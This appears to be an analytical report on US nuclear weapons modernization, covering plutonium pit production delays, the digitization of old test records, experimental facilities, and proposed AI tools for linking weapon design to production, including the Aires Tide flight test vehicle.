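NNSA has made very few pits since the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado stopped production in 1989, the year of an FBI raid on the site. Since 2018 it has planned to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River, where the plant is still under construction. Congress required by law at least 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in fiscal 2025 and 30 in fiscal 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to give details, citing classification.

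The official goals rose in 2026. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) reported that a February memo by David Beck, NNSA's head of defense programs, called for Los Alamos to make 60 pits a year by the end of 2028, twice the earlier figure, and to be able to reach 100. In April, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. According to Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*, the goals were 100 pits during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030. The administration ends in January 2029, so Los Alamos would have to average about 36 pits a year from the date of Wright's testimony to make 100 by then.

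The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found much slower progress when it examined NNSA's 28 largest construction projects. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), cost overruns on the projects with approved budgets grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and their combined delays grew from 9 years to 30.

According to GAO, NNSA's "fastest path" at Los Alamos was to install the most important equipment first, with the aim of making 30 pits a year by December 2028. The main building at Savannah River was due in September 2035 at the earliest, so Los Alamos will have to make all of the pits if NNSA is to produce 80 a year by 2030.

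As of April 2026, NNSA also had not estimated the full cost of establishing pit production in a way that met GAO's standards. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that the agency still had no integrated master schedule for its plutonium work, although GAO had asked for one in 2020. The Department of Energy commissioned its own study of the program's management but refused to release it. Horwath's *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study* (2026) reported in August that the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico had sued for a copy.

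Critics question both the schedule and the need for so many pits. NNSA argues that plutonium aging makes new pits necessary. Nuclear Watch New Mexico replied in its *Formal Comments on the Pit Production Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) that NNSA could reuse some of about 15,000 existing pits. It cited a 2006 study by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the government, which found that most types of pit should last more than 100 years. Pits in the stockpile are roughly 37 to 48 years old.

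JASON looked at the question again in 2025 and found no imminent risk from aging, but still recommended restoring the ability to make pits in case problems appear later. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argued that this supports having the capability but not a requirement for 80 pits a year. This seems right as far as aging is concerned, but NNSA also wants pits for new warheads, and JASON's findings on aging can't settle whether the country should build those.

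### Whether chemistry is the bottleneck

The delays that GAO described came mostly from problems with suppliers, space and staffing, not chemistry. At Los Alamos, gloveboxes arrived late, partly because few vendors were qualified to make them and those vendors had other customers. Several projects needed the same space inside one plutonium building, and the contractor supplied too few electricians for one of those projects. At Savannah River, the contractor had trouble hiring design engineers and missed its performance targets.

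The technology itself was fairly mature. NNSA officials told GAO that all 146 critical technologies for the Savannah River building and one of the main Los Alamos equipment projects had reached at least level 7 on the department's nine-level readiness scale. At that level, engineers have demonstrated a full-scale prototype in realistic conditions. The plants therefore already have workable methods, though better ones may exist.

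Other warhead materials have similar problems. In each case below, NNSA needs a new building, and the building is late or over its original budget.

| Material | New facility | Earlier cost estimate | Later cost estimate | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Main building, Savannah River | $6.9–11.1 billion | $23.5 billion | September 2035 or later |
| Uranium | Main process building, Y-12 | $4.73 billion | $7.45 billion | About 6 years late |
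| Lithium | Main processing building, Y-12 | $0.87–1.5 billion | More than $6 billion | About 6 years late |
| High explosives | Production facility, Pantex | Up to $699 million | $721 million | Possibly 4 years late |

The plutonium figure comes from ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (October 2026), the later uranium figure from Liang, and the other later estimates from GAO. NNSA officials blamed the lithium overrun on an inadequate early design and flawed planning assumptions, among other factors. The explosives project stopped for more than a year while NNSA requested no money for it.

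A new purification method could slow pit production at first, because Los Alamos would have to install the equipment, analyze its hazards and qualify the changed process. At Savannah River, where the plant's design is well advanced, engineers might have to redesign part of it. Saving a few months of research would offset little of this delay.

The benefits would come later, once the plants were running. A method that took fewer steps or less glovebox space would let a crowded building produce more pits, and one that exposed workers to less radiation would let them do more of the work. Better monitoring could reduce the number of pits that fail inspection. These are good reasons to do the research, but the improvements are unlikely to make much difference to the 2028 and 2030 targets, which depend mostly on equipment, skilled workers and space.

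## Old test records and new experiments

The United States no longer tests nuclear weapons by exploding them, so evidence about how they behave has to come from records of past tests or smaller experiments. The Department of Energy's February list includes a challenge for each. "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research" proposes using AI to turn old records into data for simulations. "Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities" proposes software that would help a few crowded facilities run more experiments and learn more from each one.

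### The records of 1,054 tests

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. The Nevada National Security Site (2023) counts 928 in Nevada, 828 of them underground, and 126 elsewhere, including the Pacific, Alaska and Mississippi. Anyone can look up the names and dates in NNSA's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992, September 2015* (2015), but many of the measurements are classified.

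The largest known collection of test records is at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its classified library, the National Security Research Center, has tens of millions of documents, films, photographs, microfiche sheets and other items (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). The laboratory opened the center in 2019 after decades of merging small libraries and archives. In *Archives for the future* (Snead, 2026), one of the center's managers says that "today's stockpile depends upon" historical data because current weapons engineers use it to make decisions.

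Some of the records are in poor condition. The library's staff found 68 reels of early test footage on nitrate film, which catches fire easily and becomes toxic as it decays. They kept the reels in a special freezer until they had a safe way to handle them. The February entry gives two reasons for the project: such records could be lost, and much of the archive exists only on paper or film, which software can't search.

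### From a scanned page to a simulation

The department wants AI to do more than make the archive searchable. Suppose a folder from the 1960s contains a typed report, a drawing of a metal part and a photograph of an instrument's screen. The proposed software would process it in roughly five steps:

1. Optical character recognition turns the typed page into text, while image software identifies the drawing and the photograph.
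2. Another program extracts the facts, such as the name of the test, the material and each measurement with its unit.
3. Geometry software works out the part's three-dimensional shape from the flat drawing.
4. Meshing software divides that shape into small cells, because a physics simulation calculates pressure, temperature and movement cell by cell.
5. The software links the model to the recorded result of the test, so that physicists can run the simulation and compare the two.

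The department says this would cut cataloging work by a factor of ten. It wants staff to start with the most valuable records, but it doesn't say how many there are or what the project would cost.

Los Alamos already does much of the first two steps. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million documents on the laboratory's classified network. Its developers first interviewed weapons experts and mapped related concepts. They used software to catalog the archive because the work would have taken one person about 2,000 years by hand. Older character recognition tools misread many pages, which left the documents badly indexed. The team has since rescanned documents with better tools and used large language models to summarize them and pick out keywords, which experts can review.

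Terrier answers a question with results from relevant documents instead of a general answer written by AI. This makes mistakes easier to catch, since an engineer can read the originals.

In a pilot project, a new high-speed scanner saved 36 hours of staff time on six boxes of records, according to Snead. The library expects it to do the work of eight to ten ordinary scanners.

Steps three to five are harder, and neither the department nor Los Alamos has published an example of AI completing them for a weapon test. Finding the right drawing saves an engineer time, but a usable model also needs the dimensions and materials of the device that exploded, which may differ from the drawing.

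### Checking simulations against old tests

Physicists can't calculate everything in a nuclear explosion from basic theory, so they adjust some quantities in their simulations until the results match old tests. Matching those same tests is therefore weak evidence that a simulation is right. Newly recovered records could provide more tests that physicists didn't use for the adjustment, and agreement with those would be much better evidence. This benefit would disappear if developers trained an AI model on the whole archive, so the laboratories would need to set some tests aside for checking.

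A Livermore project to rescan films of atmospheric tests is the best public example of what old records can offer. The United States conducted 210 of these tests and filmed them with multiple cameras at around 2,400 frames per second, according to *Weapon Physicist Declassifies Rescued Nuclear Test Films*. About 10,000 films ended up in vaults across the country.

In *Summary of the Atmospheric Test Data (Film Scanning and Re-Analysis) Project*, Murray (2017) estimated that the film would last 100 years at most. Many reels already showed signs of decay, and a few could not be saved. Copying them onto new film would have altered the images unpredictably, so the team had each film cleaned, scanned it twice and saved every frame as a separate image.

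Physicists can estimate a bomb's yield, the energy it releases, from how quickly its fireball grows. In a simple model of the early fireball,

E ≈ ρR⁵/t²

where E is the energy, ρ is the density of the air, R is the fireball's radius and t is the time since the explosion. Because the radius is raised to the fifth power, measuring it 5% too large makes the yield about 28% too high. A small improvement in locating the edge of the fireball therefore makes a big difference.

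The digital scans show that edge more clearly. Greg Spriggs, the physicist in charge, told the public radio station WQCS (2017) that some of the old yields were off by 20% or 30%. Murray expected the new analysis to reduce the uncertainty by up to a factor of ten. Analysts in the 1950s and 1960s used only a small part of the information in the films because their methods were so slow, whereas a computer can measure every frame.

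Errors in the old yields also affected later work, because physicists had tested their simulations against the original film analyses, as Scientific American's *Blasts from the Past* describes. For example, if the records gave 20 kilotons for a test that really released 25, an accurate simulation would have looked 25% too high, and adjusting it to match the record would have made it less accurate.

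The films show explosions from outside, so they reveal more about total energy and effects than about what happened inside the device. About four-fifths of American tests took place underground, with no fireball to film. For those tests, physicists depend on instrument readings and debris samples, and nobody has published a comparable reanalysis of this evidence.

### What can go wrong in the archive

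A misread number is the simplest problem. If software misses the decimal point in "1.5 mm," it records the part as ten times too thick. A missing unit is harder to spot, because a thickness of 2 could be plausible in either millimeters or inches. Software can flag physically impossible values, but this check would miss many errors. In the third step, a program that fills gaps in a damaged drawing may produce a neat shape with an invented dimension. Engineers would need to see which dimensions came from the page and which the software inferred.

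Context is easy to lose as well. A reading may make sense only to someone who knows that an instrument was faulty that day or that the crew changed the device after finishing the drawing. That information might be in another folder or laboratory, or it might be lost, since most of the people who created the records have left. The public versions of the Livermore films are a small example. Their titles give a code name but no date or place, and the files lack the timing information needed to calculate yield.

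The last problem is secrecy. Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined, which officials call classification by compilation. An AI tool that connects millions of records could therefore produce a classified answer from unclassified pages. Even on a secure network, users need both a clearance and a work-related reason to see a file. The Terrier team had to build these limits into its system. Each new archive will make them harder to manage, particularly if an answer combines files the user is allowed to see with files they aren't.

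### Three ways to study a weapon without exploding it

In a hydrodynamic test, or hydrotest, engineers build a mock-up of the part of a warhead that implodes, using another metal in place of plutonium. They set off explosives around it inside a steel vessel, and the metal becomes hot enough to flow like water. Los Alamos runs these tests at its Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT). Two accelerators set at a right angle, each in a building about as long as a football field, produce x-ray pulses that photograph the implosion from two sides.

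In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress real plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025) describes how they do this at PULSE, a laboratory almost 1,000 feet below the Nevada desert. Workers then permanently seal the vessel used for the experiment in a tunnel.

Researchers use the National Ignition Facility at Livermore to study what happens at higher temperatures. Its 192 laser beams can heat and compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen until the atoms fuse, as they do in the second stage of a modern warhead. In other experiments, researchers measure how materials behave under extreme pressure or radiation.

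| Facility | What scientists test | Public rate |
|---|---|---|
| DARHT, Los Alamos | Mock weapon parts without plutonium | 6 to 8 major experiments a year |
| PULSE, Nevada | Plutonium compressed by explosives | 34 subcritical experiments from 1997 to May 2024, or a little over one a year |
| National Ignition Facility, Livermore | Fusion capsules and samples of materials | Around 400 laser shots a year, only some of them with fusion fuel |

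The DARHT figure comes from Gibson (2026), in *Upgrades underway*, and the number of subcritical experiments from ThePrint.

The department's complaint about backlogs fits the public record. NNSA wants more than ten major experiments a year at DARHT, but the machine is 27 years old, and all experiments stopped for four months from December 2025 while staff upgraded it. They plan further maintenance every year. In Nevada, Livermore had hoped to start a series called Nimble in spring 2022. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 26 No. 49* reported that delays accumulated while the underground laboratory was in cold standby for much of the year. The first shot took place on 14 May 2024, according to NNSA (2024).

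Hydrotest 3681 took eight years, from the start of planning in 2017 to firing in July 2025 (Gibson, 2026, *Challenges accepted*). The pandemic delayed it first, followed by staff turnover, design changes and trouble making and assembling the parts. Then the accelerator lost one of its cells and a camera began to fail.

Better software might have predicted the equipment failures or rearranged the schedule around them. It couldn't have done much about the pandemic, and it would have only partly solved the manufacturing problems.

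In Nevada, a new system called ZEUS will fire neutrons through imploding plutonium to measure how close it comes to a sustained chain reaction. Another new machine there, Scorpius, will take four x-ray images in sequence near the end of an implosion and should be ready in the early 2030s. Builders have to take the 400-foot accelerator underground in pieces that fit in an elevator, sometimes with less than an inch to spare.

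### The "facility operating system"

In the February entry, the department calls its proposed software a "facility operating system." AI agents would plan and schedule experiments, "steer execution in real time" and combine measurements with simulations as results come in. The software would use a digital twin of each facility, and people would approve important steps. In July, the department merged most of this into a broader entry on experiments, design and production.

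Planning is probably the most useful of these jobs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the steps in a subcritical experiment include choosing a question about plutonium, designing the experiment, making the device, developing the instruments and preparing the underground site. A delay in any of them can leave the facility idle. An agent could track them all and suggest which experiment to move forward when another is late.

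Real-time steering would be less useful because the experiments are too short for anyone to redirect once they start. The important part of an implosion lasts a few millionths of a second, and a shot at Livermore's laser is even shorter. In practice, the software could adjust the instruments during setup, warn operators of a fault before the countdown ends, or use the results of one shot to change the next. This would still help, especially at the laser, which fires often enough for scientists to try an idea and soon try again.

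The department expects the system to increase the number of experiments and reduce the number of expensive physical tests that NNSA needs. These goals are compatible if the facilities run more of the informative experiments and drop the others, but to do that they must be able to tell in advance which experiments will be informative.

### Choosing the next experiment

One way to do so is to calculate how much each experiment would be expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose the supplier of a foam used in a warhead goes out of business, and engineers find a replacement. Physicists have two models of how the new foam collapses under pressure and consider them equally likely. They can express their uncertainty in bits:

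H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each model, and the formula adds up the terms for both. The uncertainty is 1 bit when the two models are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected information from an experiment is the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty remaining afterwards.

Imagine three possible experiments, each of which can point to either model:

| Experiment | Chance of pointing to the right model | Facility time | Expected information | Information per week |
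|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size mock implosion | 90% | 3 weeks | 0.53 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Test of a small foam sample | 80% | 1 week | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Repeat of an old test with a different foam | 60% | 1 week | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits |

The full-size test gives the most information of any single test, but small-sample tests give more per week. Three small tests would take as long as the full-size one and together provide about 0.59 bits, slightly more than its 0.53. Based on these numbers alone, a planner would choose the small tests.

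That could be a mistake, because the calculation assumes the three tests go wrong independently. If all the samples come from one bad batch, they could all mislead in the same way. Both models might also be wrong, and an agent choosing only between them would have no reason to pick an experiment that could reveal a third possibility. Looking for surprises is one of the main reasons to run a full-size test. Human experts would need to question the list of models as well as approve the agent's choice.

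### AI results from fusion experiments

Most of the published AI work on these facilities concerns fusion, where less of the research is secret. In the strongest result, Livermore scientists trained a neural network on simulations, combined it with data from earlier laser shots, and used it to forecast the shot of December 2022, the first to produce more fusion energy than the laser delivered to the target. They reported in the journal Science in August 2025 that they had put the chance of success at more than 70%. The forecast was a real test because they made it before the shot, but a single success can't show whether the estimated probability was accurate.

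Other researchers have given AI agents part of the design work. Brown, Boureima and their coauthors (2025) connected reasoning models to physics codes, and the resulting agents designed fusion capsules that ignited in simulation. At Livermore, the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) turns requests in ordinary language into input files for MARBL, a physics code that runs on the El Capitan supercomputer, according to R&D World's *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design*. Jon Belof, who leads the project, told Nuclear Engineering International (*AI speeds up fusion target design*) that many people found the idea of combining AI with shockwave physics strange when his team started in 2019.

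A capsule, like a candidate material for warheads, may rank highly in simulation because of an error in the code, so only a shot can show whether the capsule works.

Los Alamos has tried a different approach with Prospero, a language model that it trained with the chip company NVIDIA. Gibson (2026), in *When AI meets fusion*, reports that the developers gave it 1.3 million documents on fusion research. To test it, NVIDIA used another model to generate 33,000 questions and drew 600 at random. Los Alamos experts narrowed these to 450. A high score would show knowledge of the subject but not an ability to design experiments. As of April 2026, the team still had to work out how to feed in real experimental data. The team eventually plans to ask Prospero for a new experiment, run it and have the model improve on the result.

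No laboratory has published a case of AI choosing a hydrotest or managing a subcritical experiment. The fusion results are encouraging, but the laser's frequent shots give AI developers far more feedback than one plutonium experiment a year would.

### Whether better data weakens the case for nuclear testing

US policy on testing is still ambiguous. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests Trump ordered in autumn 2025 would not involve nuclear explosions, but the president's wording did not rule them out. Scoles wrote in Scientific American that the new data for Genesis would not come from weapon tests "at least for now."

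NNSA set off a chemical explosion in Nevada in September 2026, especially to help detect "decoupled" tests, in which a country explodes a nuclear device inside a large underground chamber to muffle the shock. The United States says that China did this in June 2020. Singh (2026) reported in *US says it conducted experiment* that China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for resuming American tests. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the administration has also sought an agreement with China on visits to each other's nuclear sites.

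Supporters of testing argue that simulations are not enough for new weapons. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that the United States should test new warheads in the real world and not rely only on computer models. This argument has some merit, because old test records are weaker evidence about unfamiliar designs, and AI cannot recover measurements that were never taken.

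Many weapons scientists think they can do their work without nuclear explosions. Joseph Martz, who joined Los Alamos in the 1980s, described testing to Gibson as "the world's biggest shortcut," because it let designers see whether a weapon worked without understanding all the details. He said experiments and simulations now let them make sound judgments about performance. JASON's finding that plutonium aging poses no imminent risk, which Spaulding and Asplund discuss, also weakens the argument for testing the existing stockpile.

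A single test would provide little evidence of reliability. By the earlier formula for consecutive passes, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. The detailed physical measurements from a test could help with a new design, but the United States would have to weigh that benefit against what its rivals could learn. It has conducted 1,054 tests and China about 45. If both resumed testing, China would probably gain more from each test, as the experts Losey interviewed warned. Using AI to extract more from old records widens the American lead without giving other countries a reason to test.

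Better data won't always increase confidence in a warhead. Suppose a warhead's margin, M, is 10 and the uncertainty, U, is 5, for a ratio of 2. If new analysis cuts U to 2 and leaves M unchanged, the ratio rises to 5 and the case for a test becomes weaker. But if the same analysis also shows that M was really 3, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the laboratories would have less confidence in the warhead. They could repair it or return to an older design, but some officials would probably call for a test.

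On balance, both challenges should weaken the case for testing warheads that resemble those exploded before 1992. They could strengthen the case for testing new designs, because faster experiments and simulations would let engineers propose more unusual weapons, for which the old records are a poorer guide. NNSA could limit the pressure to test by keeping new warheads close to proven designs, but it would give up some of the flexibility it wants from modernization.

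## Linking weapon design to weapon production

New warheads depend on both design laboratories and factories. In "Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence," a challenge on the February list, the Department of Energy calls the handoff between them "slow and inefficient." It proposes an AI system that would cover both design and manufacturing and provide "new weapons systems" in "a fraction of the traditional time and cost." The department doesn't promise new weapons so directly in any other February challenge.

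### How a part gets into production

NNSA's contractors make or buy thousands of parts for the stockpile, according to GAO (2025). Sandia designs many of the non-nuclear ones, and the Kansas City plant makes or buys them. A metal housing that protects a weapon's electronics might go through these steps:

1. Sandia's engineers turn the military's requirements, such as the vibration the weapon must survive, into a design. They send Kansas City drawings, a computer model and a specification for the metal.
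2. Kansas City's engineers choose machines and suppliers and decide how to inspect the finished part.
3. The plant makes trial housings, and engineers measure and test them.
4. If a housing fails, or the plant can't make it reliably, Kansas City asks for a change. Sandia checks whether the change would affect anything else and issues a new drawing.
5. The sites repeat the trials and changes until both accept that the plant can make good housings.

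Rework often starts with a requirement that looked reasonable on the drawing but is hard to meet in production. For example, a designer may want a hole within 0.02 mm of its ideal position when the plant's machine is only accurate to 0.05 mm. The designer may have chosen 0.02 mm out of caution, without knowing how hard it would be to achieve. By the time anyone finds out, the plant has bought tools and scrapped parts. Loosening the requirement could also mean changing a bolt, a neighboring part and a test fixture at another site. Other rework has simpler causes, such as an engineer working from an old drawing.

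Software that compared each new drawing with the plant's machine records could catch the problem on the first day. If each round of trials has a 25% chance of success, the plant will need four rounds on average. Raising the chance to 50% would cut the average to two.

The savings for a whole weapon are smaller, because a warhead can't enter production until its last essential part is ready. If 100 parts each have a 99% chance of being on time, the chance that all 100 are on time is only 37%. The W80-4, a refurbished warhead for a new air-launched cruise missile, is an example. Williams (2026) told Congress in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* that NNSA had completed the first canned subassembly, the sealed unit that contains the warhead's second stage, 18 months early. The first complete warhead was still due in 2027.

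According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads*, NNSA planned the W80-4's final design review for November 2025 and full-scale production for January 2030, more than four years later. One supplier was also planning to stop making an explosive material that the warhead needs. AI might have predicted that sooner, but NNSA would still have to find a replacement.

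NNSA was trying to improve the handoff from design to production before Genesis. In 2022 it published proposals to reform how the agency and its contractors work, according to GAO's *Fully Incorporating Leading Practices for Agency Reform* (2025). It also has a "digital thread" program to give every site the same drawings and models and connect those files to factory systems. NNSA's *NSE Digital Transformation Update for EFCOG* (2025) reports strong support from the team developing the W93, a new submarine warhead, but also "many challenges."

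### The "nuclear security enterprise twin"

The department calls the proposed system the "nuclear security enterprise twin." It would combine surrogate models of weapon physics, digital twins of production lines and AI agents that pass information between them. The surrogates would be "physics-constrained," meaning developers build known physical laws, such as conservation of energy, into them.

For the housing, an agent might propose a thinner wall. A surrogate would estimate whether the wall could survive the vibration, and the factory twin would estimate how long the housing would take to machine and how many would fail inspection. The agent would then use both estimates to propose another design. The best choice might be a housing that was 2% heavier but took half as long to make, an option the designer might never learn of under the current process.

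To build the twin, NNSA would need common data formats, a record of where each number came from and a way to work across networks with different levels of secrecy. It has made some progress on the last. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (June 2026) reported that NNSA had authorized its first agency-wide cloud system for secret and restricted data, partly to support Genesis.

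The laboratories also have some of the AI components. Since 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has run a project called Vidya to develop machine learning for weapon design, including methods that work with little data and produce results people can explain. Livermore's MADA, the assistant for designing fusion targets, is already an agentic workflow, and its team includes staff from Los Alamos and Sandia. But NNSA hasn't published an example of a system that joins weapon design to production across its sites.

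### How a surrogate can mislead

A surrogate that is very accurate on designs like those it was trained on can be badly wrong on a new one. Suppose developers train a surrogate on simulations of metal walls between 3 and 5 mm thick. In that range, a wall fails when the metal itself gives way, so its strength is proportional to its thickness. Below 2.5 mm, the wall buckles first and its strength falls with the cube of its thickness, but none of the training simulations include buckling.

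| Wall thickness | In the training range? | Surrogate's prediction | True strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | Yes | 100 kN | 100 kN |
| 3 mm | Yes | 60 kN | 60 kN |
| 2 mm | No | 40 kN | 26 kN |
| 1.5 mm | No | 30 kN | 11 kN |

An agent looking for the lightest wall that can hold a load of 30 kilonewtons would choose one 1.5 mm thick. The real wall would fail at about a third of that load, because the model leaves out buckling. As with candidate materials, searching for the best design makes this kind of error more likely. Building conservation of energy into the model wouldn't prevent it. The developers would have to know that buckling mattered and include it.

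One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several surrogates and see how much their predictions differ. Large differences are a useful warning. But here, the surrogates could all learn the same straight line and agree on 30 kN, so the estimated uncertainty would be small.

A simple range check would catch this mistake, since 1.5 mm is thinner than anything in the training data. The check works less well for complicated parts, because every feature could be within its range while the combination was new. If a design has 20 features and each can be large or small, there are more than a million combinations, and 10,000 simulations would cover less than 1% of them.

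There is also a difference between how well a surrogate imitates a simulation and how well the simulation matches reality. If the two errors are independent, engineers can combine them:

U = √(U₁² + U₂²)

where U₁ is the surrogate's uncertainty and U₂ is the simulation's. With a margin M of 10, a U₁ of 3 and a U₂ of 4, the total uncertainty is 5 and M/U is 2. Someone who counted only the surrogate's error would get 3.3 and feel much too confident.

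NNSA is funding a $16 million university center that will study how far engineers can trust simulations of hypersonic flight and of temperatures too high to reproduce in a laboratory (University of Utah, 2025).

### What human approval can catch

The department wants "human-in-the-loop orchestration with auditable controls," so people would approve at least some of what the agents do. An experienced engineer would probably question a 1.5 mm wall. People are also good at noticing when an agent has misunderstood a requirement or an important test is missing.

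Engineers are more likely to miss a small error when it is buried in thousands of simulation results, especially if they see only a summary. An engineer who has to approve 200 changes in a 40-hour week also has only 12 minutes for each. An audit log would help investigators find out who approved a bad change, but it wouldn't make engineers review changes more carefully.

Human approval is most useful when the reviewer has evidence that didn't come from the surrogate. Before accepting the thin wall, for example, engineers could run the full simulation, build a few housings and break them. This would use up some of the time AI had saved, but much less than testing every design the agent considered would.

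### The "AI-integrated Certification Environment"

Certification is the design laboratories' formal judgment that a warhead meets the military's requirements. The department wants to move from "document-based processes" to an "AI-integrated Certification Environment," in which engineers would use shared models to make decisions.

Suppose the military raises the highest temperature at which a weapon must work from 60°C to 70°C. If the requirements, designs and test results were in separate documents, engineers would have to search the test reports for parts that nobody had tested above 60°C. If those records were linked, software could list the parts in seconds, and AI agents could prepare new simulations. This would be a substantial improvement even if AI never judged whether a part was acceptable.

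The department doesn't say whether AI would make that judgment. "AI-integrated" could mean software that finds evidence or software that recommends whether to certify a warhead. The second kind would need much stronger proof that it worked.

NNSA would also have to write down some of its processes before it could automate them. GAO recommended that NNSA document how warhead programs identify their critical technologies. NNSA agreed and expected to finish by October 2025, then pushed the date to January 2026. In March 2026 it still hadn't finished, and it blamed the delay on changing military requirements and staff furloughs during the government shutdown.

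Sharing one model can also hide errors. A mismatch between two sites' separate records can reveal a wrong number, but sites that take the number from the same model will agree even when it is wrong. Livermore and Los Alamos review each other's warhead work, and those reviews would be less independent if both laboratories relied on the same surrogate.

### Aires Tide

The best public evidence for this way of working is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that NNSA announced on 24 June 2026. It carries no warhead and is designed to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. The full-size version is a metal cone 11 feet tall. Sandia, Los Alamos, Livermore and the Kansas City campus developed it together.

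The engineers connected a commercial AI model to their simulation software. Daniel Turner, who led Sandia's work on the vehicle, gave an example in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. An engineer might ask for a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat. The AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Turner said engineers would otherwise spend nearly all their time setting up this work by hand.

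According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the team also used AI to decide where to put sensors and electrical parts. They made a carbon fiber prototype in January 2026 and built the final version from Inconel, a heat-resistant alloy of nickel, chromium and iron. 3D printing the body's seven pieces all at once, nested inside one another, took less than six days and saved a lot of time and money.

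In May, scientists carried out two flight tests at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, dropping the vehicle from 32,000 feet each time. NNSA (2026) called both tests successful but didn't mention that the vehicles were smaller than the one displayed in Washington that summer. Sandia describes the vehicle in its 19 May test as half-size, and Turner's team told SIGNAL Media that it had dropped two smaller versions from a hydrogen balloon. The team recovered one of the two.

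### Faster and cheaper than what?

NNSA says it developed Aires Tide "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing." It didn't publish the cost or schedule of the traditional vehicle it used for comparison.

Sandia says researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and that this would normally take about two years. By those figures, the project was about 4.8 times faster, not seven times faster as NNSA says. NNSA may have used a baseline of almost three years or compared only part of the work. The five months also exclude the May drops.

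The cost figure is even harder to check. Sandia's Deborah Frincke said the laboratories were "producing these vehicles in weeks, at 15 times lower costs," which seems to refer to the cost of making each vehicle, not of the whole project. Turner said his team has data from similar work but hasn't released them. It isn't clear whether the figure includes staff time, supercomputers or the failed attempts that usually come with a new method.

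Nobody has separated the effect of AI from the effect of 3D printing. Aerospace Testing International notes that other aerospace companies have used similar printing methods, including Saab and Divergent, which made a large printed fuselage. A fair test would have one team design a printed vehicle with AI and another design one without it. Until NNSA publishes such a comparison, the best-supported claim is that AI and printing together cut a two-year job to about five months.

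Genesis also deserves less credit than NNSA gives it. The work began in October 2025, before Trump signed the order creating the program, and NNSA was already trying to make flight tests quicker and more frequent. In June 2025, Los Alamos launched a test vehicle on a suborbital rocket in New Mexico. Kansas City National Security Campus' *KCNSC manufactures critical payload vehicle for test rocket* describes the launch as the first flight of a vehicle made at the plant.

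### What the test shows about warheads

The drops were much gentler than a weapon's flight. Without air resistance, an object falling from a height *h* reaches a speed of

v = √(2gh)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 32,000 feet, that is about 440 meters per second, or 1.3 times the speed of sound at sea level. A warhead from an intercontinental missile enters the atmosphere at around 7,000 meters per second, with roughly 250 times as much energy per kilogram. The drops could therefore test the vehicle's stability, sensors and structure, but not whether it would survive the heat of reentry.

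Sandia's Atrax rocket test came closer to those conditions. Engineers used it to measure vibration during reentry for the W93, which Sandia Lab News describes as the first new US nuclear weapon in development in nearly 30 years. Aerospace engineer Ross Wagnild said the flight was improving confidence in the team's simulations. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, the test also reduced uncertainty about the aerodynamic forces that make a vehicle's internal parts vibrate. A twin for weapon design would need measurements like these to check its models.

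A warhead is also harder to engineer than a test vehicle because it contains plutonium and high explosives, has to remain safe in an accident, and has to work after decades in storage. NNSA can lose a test vehicle and build another. Sandia calls Aires Tide a concept demonstrator that isn't intended for production.

The project is better evidence about cooperation between sites. Turner said one of the hard parts was making sure everyone could share design files, rather than the technology or the mechanical engineering. The February challenge describes the same problem, which the team solved for one vehicle. Solving it for thousands of parts, many of them classified, will be much harder.

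### The two July entries

Two entries on the July list continue this work. The Department of Energy shares "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems" with the Department of War. "Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes" belongs to NNSA and covers work from planning experiments to checking weapons in the stockpile.

| | February: design and production | July: weapon components and systems | July: experiments, design and production |
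|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Nuclear | Conventional and nuclear | Nuclear |
| Main use of AI | Improving designs and manufacturing together | Designing, simulating, testing and certifying weapons and their parts | Applying experimental results and old data to design, production and stockpile decisions |
| Promised speed | "A fraction" of the usual time and cost | Development in months instead of years | Shorter research cycles, with no figure |
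| Role of people | "Human-in-the-loop orchestration" | Experts "monitor and steer the process" | "Human-supervised" AI |

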